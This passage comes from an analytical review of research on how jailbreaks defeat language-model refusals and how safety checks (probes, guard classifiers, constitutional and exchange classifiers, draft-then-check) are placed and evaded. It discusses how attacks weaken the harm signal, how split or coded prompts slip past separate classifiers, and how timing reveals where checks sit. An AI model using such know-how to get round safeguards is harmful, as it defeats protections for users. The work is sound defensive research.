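They then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one of these vectors from the activations as the model responded. The vector often came from a different type of jailbreak. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still succeeded:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
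| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Vectors from one type of jailbreak largely reversed other types, and did so far more reliably than random vectors. In four of these five models, the jailbreak vectors lost much of this effect when the researchers removed the part along the harmfulness direction. This suggests that many jailbreaks work partly by reducing the signal for harm. In MPT 7B, removing that part made almost no difference.

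Ball and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks reduced the harm signal at the end of the instruction in most models. But the size of the reduction didn't match how often a jailbreak worked. Asking for a poem produced one of the largest reductions, although it succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. The researchers conclude that reduced recognition of harm is a central mechanism but not the only one.

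The success of vectors across jailbreak types is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems. Each vector comes from comparing prompts the model tends to answer with prompts it tends to refuse, so it may represent whether the model will refuse as well as why. If so, subtracting it could make refusal more likely regardless of how the jailbreak worked. Measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests under the same intervention would show how general this effect is. The intervention also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

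Other studies disagree about whether the harm signal survives a jailbreak. Zou and colleagues reported that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, but they tested one model and two types of jailbreak. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found that an early pattern of activations associated with refusal often persists even when an attack suppresses the final refusal signal. By contrast, Leong and colleagues found that the successful jailbreaks they studied weakened the harm signal at every template token.

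The type of attack probably explains some of the disagreement, since rewriting a request can change the harm signal, but the response prefixes in Kwon's experiments did not.

### One mechanism or many?

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether different jailbreaks share the same internal features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and ran the resulting prompts on five open models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500.

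The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. When the training and test data used the same jailbreak methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then left one method out of training and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy across these tests was 41 to 64% in four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe. In the fifth, Ministral-8B, it was 74 to 79%.

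Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different attacks rely on different features. But the probes may have been badly calibrated for new methods. They were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, but success rates varied widely between methods. If a new method succeeded 10% of the time, a probe could rank its prompts correctly and still predict far too many successes. A score based only on ranking would show whether this happened. The researchers also acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

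They also used a probe to adjust the activations while models answered plain harmful requests. Average compliance rose from 21% to 41% when they pushed the activations towards predicted jailbreak success, and fell to 5% when they pushed the other way. The features the probe found therefore affect compliance, but this experiment doesn't show whether different jailbreaks use different features.

The conflict with Ball and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because their vectors represent the difference between a jailbreak and a plain request, while the probes distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Different attacks could begin with different features and still lead to the same late change, a weaker refusal signal. *JailbreakScope* supports the idea of a common late change. Across five models and seven kinds of attack, it found that jailbreaks tend to strengthen components that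 promote agreement and weaken those that produce refusal.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue that researchers should explain individual jailbreaks before looking for a universal cause. They take a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, then search for the fewest changes to the activations that make the model refuse the jailbroken version.

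Each change involves one token and one feature from a sparse autoencoder. The method replaces the feature's value with its value at the matching token in the refused request. To choose the next change, it estimates how much each candidate would move the model's first-token probabilities towards those for the refused request:

estimated effect = (∇D · v) × [(h₀ − h) · v]

Here D is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, ∇D is its gradient with respect to the token's activation h, v is the feature's direction, and h₀ is the matching activation from the refused request. The best candidate has the most negative value, meaning the largest expected fall in D. The method repeats the calculation after every change because one change can alter the effect of the next.

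In Llama-3.1-8B, about six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average. Two earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, generally failed even after 20 changes. In the early layers, most changes were to tokens in the user's instruction. In the middle layers, more were to the template tokens, which fits other evidence that refusal forms there.

For one role-play jailbreak about illegal firearms, researchers restored refusal with two changes at layer 11. They strengthened a feature that is active on harmful requests and weakened a feature that is active on harmless requests for computer code. The jailbreak therefore seems to have both reduced the signal for harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming work. At layer 3, restoring refusal required five changes. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and the researchers think they probably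 misinterpreted that feature.

In the main results, a response counts as a refusal if its first token matches that of the original refusal. This is a serious weakness, because the method chooses changes that affect this token, and the rest of the response could still help the user. Kumar and Ahuja checked some full responses and acknowledge that the first-token test sometimes fails. The method also has over 12 million candidate changes to choose from for a 100-token prompt, since Llama's autoencoder has more than 125,000 features. The changes it finds are enough to alter the first token, but other sets of changes might work too.

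### Why one missing control matters

A student project shows how easily an internal signal can suggest the wrong mechanism. Hoffend (2025) measured how activations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct changed across its 80 layers for 300 sets of three prompts. Each set had a base prompt, a variant and a paraphrase of the base. At each layer l, he calculated:

S(l) = d(base, variant) − d(base, paraphrase)

Here d is one minus the cosine similarity, so S is large when the variant changes the activations more than an ordinary rewording does. In most sets, the base was harmless and the variant was harmful. In those sets, S grew through most of the network, peaked around layers 74 to 77, and fell by 6 to 13% by the last layer. In the 60 sets with jailbreak variants, S peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

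One possible reading is that the model detects the harm and late layers then override that detection, though Hoffend doesn't claim to have shown this. Jailbreaks often contain role-play or imitation system messages, and this unusual formatting could produce the same pattern. Hoffend notes that the study lacks a control for this, which would be harmless requests with jailbreak-style formatting.

If the signal for those harmless prompts also peaked near layer 66 and then fell by about half, formatting would be enough to explain the pattern, and the drop would not be evidence of a safety override. If the signal kept rising instead, the original drop would depend on combining the formatting with a harmful request, and an override would be more plausible. A smaller drop would suggest that formatting explains part of the effect.

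A more basic problem is that the base prompt in the published example of a jailbreak set is the same harmful request without the jailbreak wording, so S measures the effect of the wording, not of harm. A late drop could then mean the model was about to respond to both prompts the same way, perhaps by refusing both. The post gives no compliance rates that would settle this. If the drop was just as large when the model refused, it couldn't explain why jailbreaks succeed.

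A better test is to compare how well late layers distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one when both use the same jailbreak wording and when both use plain wording. If the layers distinguished the two requests less well in the jailbreak wording, the jailbreak would be weakening the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers could then restore the lost difference in those layers to see whether refusal returned.

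### Does a jailbreak overload the model?

A complicated jailbreak might use up processing capacity that the model needs to recognise harm or refuse. This is close to the cost hypothesis, but capacity would have to mean something like how much information the model can keep in its activations or combine across a long prompt. It can't simply mean the number of operations, because the model performs more of them on a longer prompt.

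*The Jailbreak Tax* is relevant because it measures how much accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

tax = (accuracy without safety training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safety training

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between jailbreaks that were similarly good at avoiding refusal. Some reduced accuracy on maths by up to 92%. A method that fills the prompt with example conversations caused very little loss, even though it makes the prompt much longer. A jailbreak can therefore bypass refusal without noticeably overloading the model.

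The tax provides almost no evidence about how much computation refusal needs. It counts only the questions that the model answered, so it measures the quality of those answers after refusal has failed. A large tax could also occur because rewording a question removed important information.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced accuracy much less in Anthropic's stronger models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five scientific benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, and accuracy fell further on the benchmark that depended most on reasoning than on the one that depended least on it.

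Zhu and colleagues suggest that complex jailbreaks may compete with reasoning for the same capacity, but they didn't test this. Another explanation is that weaker models misread the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Haiku 4.5 failed to decode some that Opus 4.5 could read. The study also scored accuracy over all questions, so any refusal would have counted as a wrong answer. In a preliminary test of longer tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks. Because that version was trained only to be helpful, competition from refusal is unlikely to have caused the loss.

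A direct test of overload would pair plain harmful requests with harmless side tasks of increasing difficulty, keeping length and format the same. If capacity matters, the refusal gap should shrink as the side task gets harder. Running looped models with fewer loops did shrink the gap, but partly because the models refused more harmless requests.

### How measurement errors can imitate a mechanism

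Many studies identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". If the true refusal rate is r, the measured rate is:

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Here, s is the share of real refusals that the search detects, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as refusals. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time and f is 2%. If a jailbreak bans the usual refusal phrases, s might fall from 95% to 60%. The measured refusal rate would then drop from 76% to 48%, even though the model still refused 80% of the time.

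Scoring every response except a refusal as compliance can reverse a comparison between models. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo encoded requests, 3% of its responses complied, 6% refused and 91% were unclear. This scoring would put its compliance rate at 94%, compared with 34% for GPT-4. The weaker model had failed to decode the requests, but its score would make it look as though the encoding had overloaded its safety training.

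Automated judges make related mistakes. In the study by Ball and colleagues, the judges rated one type of jailbreak as 86% successful on Qwen1.5 14B. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model often just repeated the harmful question, so they excluded that jailbreak from their main analysis for this model. The activations for such responses may still show a strong harm signal, so researchers who count these responses as successful jailbreaks could wrongly conclude that the model recognised the harm and complied anyway.

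Interventions can also damage the text. Ball and colleagues found that random vectors sometimes led to answers that no longer addressed the question, which lowers a jailbreak's success rate without restoring refusal. Kirch and colleagues used a judge that doesn't count vague and incoherent responses as successes, but a low success rate can still result from broken text as well as refusals. Researchers need to count refusals, harmful compliance and unusable text separately, and check a sample of each by hand.

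### Predictions and results

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same jailbreak.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Refusal returns when the model can decline without breaking an instruction | Reversing a ban on refusal wording cut success from 25% to 0% in GPT-4; no direct test of an added option to decline |
| Mismatched generalisation | Unusual formats work only on models that can read them, and safety training on a format closes the gap | Encoded requests worked on GPT-4 but rarely on GPT-3.5 Turbo; Claude v1.3 resisted role-play but not other attacks |
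| Reduced recognition of harm | The harm signal falls when a jailbreak succeeds, and restoring it brings back refusal | Supported in most models that Ball and colleagues tested, but the size of the fall doesn't track success |
| Overloaded capacity | Harder side tasks shrink the refusal gap at the same length and format | No direct test; some jailbreaks succeed with almost no loss of accuracy |
| Separate mechanisms | Features that predict success for one attack fail for others, and each attack needs a different repair | Probes transferred poorly in four of five models, but vectors from one type of jailbreak reversed others |

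## Where can a safety check be placed, and what does it cost?

Developers can block jailbreaks without knowing exactly why they work, by adding a check separate from the model's own refusals. The check can run before the model processes the prompt, right after it processes the prompt, while it writes the response, or after it finishes a draft. A later check can be based on more text, but it either delays the response or lets the reader see some of it before the check finishes.

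### What each position can see

In the earlier example, an 8-billion-parameter model reads a 500-token prompt and writes an 800-token answer, which takes 20.8 trillion operations. We assume here that a 4-billion-parameter guard model does every check except the one at the end of prompt processing, where a linear probe reads the main model's activations.

| Position | What the check can see | What it must miss | Delay before the first word | Added operations |
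|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads the prompt | The text of the prompt | Harm that appears only in the response | The time the guard model takes to read the prompt | 4.0 trillion |
| End of prompt processing | The model's activations on the prompt | Harm the model hasn't detected, and the whole response | Almost none | Under 0.001 trillion |
| During writing | The prompt and the response so far | Anything the model has yet to write | None, or the time to write one block of text | 10.4 trillion |
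| After a complete draft | The prompt and the whole response | Harm that depends on how someone uses the response | The time to write and check the whole response | 10.4 trillion |

A safety check on the prompt can stop a request before the main model runs. If the check is on a finished draft, the model has already done all the computation needed to write the answer.

The figure for checking a response while it is being written assumes that the guard model stores its results for text it has already read. If it reread all the text at each check, it would read 7,600 tokens over eight checks at 100-token intervals, instead of 1,300.

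Probes take far less computation than guard models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A 4-billion-parameter guard model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Kwon's prompt-side monitor is a probe of this kind that runs once, at the end of the prompt, but a probe can also run at every token of the response with almost no added computation.

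### Checking a response as it appears

Chatbots usually show their responses word by word. If a check runs only every n tokens, the reader can see up to n unchecked tokens before it acts. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second, so the 800-token answer takes 16 seconds, and the check itself takes no time:

| Method | Wait for the first word | Unchecked tokens the reader can see |
|---|---|---|
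| Show text at once, check every 10 tokens | None | Up to 10 |
| Show text at once, check every 100 tokens | None | Up to 100 |
| Hold back each block of 100 tokens until it passes | 2 seconds | 0 |
| Hold back the whole response until it passes | 16 seconds | 0 |

Holding back each block of text until it passes a check reduces the harmful text a reader sees, but some can still get through. Suppose the harmful part starts at token 201 and the classifier needs 120 tokens of it to recognise the harm. The text passes the check at token 300 and fails the one at token 400. By then, the reader has seen 200 harmful tokens if the system showed text as it was generated, 100 if it held back blocks, and none if it held back the whole response.

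Even a short leak after a classifier flags a response can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. The error made one tester's report look at first like a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject area.

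Training a classifier to judge unfinished text is also difficult. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless words, and only one may turn harmful later. If the training labels describe whole conversations, the classifier learns to be unsure about the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues address this in their probe by averaging its score z over 16 tokens and giving each position t a weight in the training loss:

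z̄(t) = (1/16) Σ z(t − k), for k = 0, …, 15

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(s)), summed over all positions s

Positions where the probe gives a low harm score get very little weight, so it can rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident false alarm gets a high weight, so training penalises it heavily. Averaging prevents one odd token from stopping a response, but it probably also makes the probe react a few tokens late.

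### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen responses at every token. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. The prototype targeted content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

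About 183 people spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. No submission answered all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the test showed only that a system too strict for ordinary use can resist attack.

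The researchers compared combinations of safeguards on a sample of the testers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on a safety-trained one. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the response classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The response classifier might have caught many of the same attacks on its own, so the prompt classifier isn't necessarily the more valuable of the two.

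An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The paper notes that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic understates the effect on chemists.

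Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

Checking the prompt and the response separately can miss attacks that are recognizable only when the two are read together. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks split a request into pieces that looked harmless in the prompt, while others made the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. They replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. This made the system harder to break but required 50% more computation.

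To save computation, they then used two stages. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and p is the share of traffic passed on, the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In the first two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the second classifier alone, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. The final system's first stage is a probe on Claude's activations, which uses almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier system's.

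| System | Computation relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Testers in the paid programme had not found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

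The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in security. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the rewards and questions changed between tests.

Anthropic says in its announcement that the new system adds roughly 1% more computation and that refusals fell by 87%. The 87% compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an earlier system. Compared with the older system in the table, the fall is about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts every query the system flagged. Some of those were probably harmful, and if so, the rate of false refusals is below 0.05%.

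Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. That is plausible for some attacks, but in other studies successful jailbreaks often weakened the harm signal in the activations. A better argument for the probe is that it makes different mistakes from the external classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the two scores, fewer attacks succeeded than with either alone or with two external classifiers together. However, they tested this on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, and attackers who knew about the probe might do better. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

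### Drafting an answer before checking it

A model can also check its own draft before the reader sees anything. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) call their version Answer-Then-Check in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. The model first writes a hidden summary of its intended answer, usually one to five sentences long. It then compares the summary with written safety policies and either answers or refuses. The researchers argue that a jailbreak can disguise a request's purpose, but that the purpose becomes easier to recognise once the model starts to answer.

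They trained two open models on about 80,000 examples of this process. In the table, the safety figures are averages over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, and the refusal figures are averages over three sets of harmless prompts.

| Model | Safe responses | Harmless prompts refused | Tokens per response, harmful requests | Tokens per response, maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
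| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 50.1% | 6.7% | 538 | 834 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Answer-Then-Check | 90.5% | 5.0% | 398 | 1,124 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.3% | 7.1% | 643 | 550 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Answer-Then-Check | 89.5% | 5.5% | 462 | 911 |

The trained models were safer and also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts, so they became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their average score on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge fell by two to three percentage points.

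Responses to harmful requests became shorter because the original models often wrote long harmful answers where the new ones wrote short refusals. A model that already refused briefly would save no tokens. On harmless maths problems, responses became 35% longer in Llama and 66% longer in Qwen. Most real traffic is harmless, so the maths figures are a better guide to the computation needed in use. If all of Qwen's 361 extra tokens came before the visible answer, a reader would wait about seven more seconds at 50 tokens per second.

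The researchers reduced this extra length by adding ordinary examples that taught the model to skip the draft for normal questions. Responses to maths problems returned to roughly their original length or less, and safety stayed about the same. This version has to decide from the prompt alone whether to write a draft, so it loses some of the advantage of checking later. The results suggest that the prompt is usually enough to decide.

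Answer-Then-Check also did better than a separate guard model that screened the finished answers. With Llama Guard as the screen, the original Llama gave safe responses 78.1% of the time. Llama Guard also scored this test, so it marked some answers as unsafe after letting them through. This is probably because it screened each answer alongside the disguised prompt but scored it alongside the plain request. If so, giving a check more context can make it less reliable when an attacker wrote that context.

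Most of the improvement may come from training the model to reason about safety policies, and only a small part from having it draft an answer before checking it. The researchers also built their own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. On two kinds of attack, their version gave safe responses 90.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for Answer-Then-Check, and the two refused similar numbers of harmless prompts.

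The hidden summary can contain harmful information. A company can remove it before showing the response, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read it. Cao and colleagues addressed this with reinforcement learning that also rewards safe summaries. The resulting Llama model gave safe responses 99.3% of the time and refused 3.2% of harmless prompts. But if the summary no longer contains the harmful answer, the model must have recognised the harm before or while writing the summary, so detecting harm depends less on the later check.

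### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

Guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large guard would be slow and expensive to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in size can leave a guard unable to catch some harmful prompts, no matter how much it is trained.

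Their main result concerns a filter that reads only the prompt. It makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't see the model's weights or activations.
- Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

Under these assumptions, there are models for which someone can easily produce harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from harmless ones:

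P(filter rejects | harmful prompt) − P(filter rejects | harmless prompt) ≈ 0

The expression on the left is the filter's refusal gap on those prompts. If the filter accepts 99% of harmless prompts, it also accepts about 99% of these harmful ones.

The theorem establishes only that such models exist. The 2025 paper concedes that the behavior of the model in the proof may be contrived. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), replies that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works for any model, so one exception is enough to rule out a general guarantee. That is a fair point about guarantees, but it doesn't show how often a filter for a particular chatbot will fail.

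Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result in saying that any safety system with fewer resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities. The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's activations, so it doesn't cover a probe that reads them. Anthropic's 2026 system therefore falls outside the main theorem, though this doesn't make it secure.

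A separate theorem covers filters that read the response, even those that run for longer than the model. But it concerns harm that is very hard to judge, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. The researchers acknowledge that filtering responses is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. So neither theorem rules out an effective check on a finished response that openly gives dangerous instructions.

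The main theorem also doesn't support the cost hypothesis, because it compares a filter with a model, not refusing with complying.

A 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The proof is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and doesn't depend on the filter being weaker. It doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through or how much effort that would take. Vassilev recommends continual testing and updating, with the aim that finding new attacks would take too many resources.

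### Can outsiders tell where the checks are?

Companies seldom disclose which checks their chatbots use. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* tries to infer them from the chatbots' behaviour. It proposes a sequence of four checkpoints, in which the prompt and the response are each checked once for forbidden words and once for harmful intent. The researchers designed prompts to get past each checkpoint and compared how often these prompts succeeded on three commercial chatbots.

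Different success rates don't prove that the four checkpoints exist. A model with no separate checks could produce the same pattern if its safety training covered some kinds of prompt better than others, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The researchers also decided in advance which checkpoint each prompt would target, so a high success rate could mean that the checkpoint is weak, that it doesn't exist, or that the prompt works in some other way.

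Timing provides somewhat better evidence. If a chatbot checks only finished drafts, refusals should take longer when the user asks for a longer answer, whereas the requested length should make little difference if it checks the prompt. The paper cites Deng and colleagues, who used response times to infer that some commercial chatbots check text as they generate it. Timing is harder to interpret with reasoning models, because a hidden reasoning trace also delays the response. The company could test this directly by switching off one check at a time and seeing which attacks then succeed.
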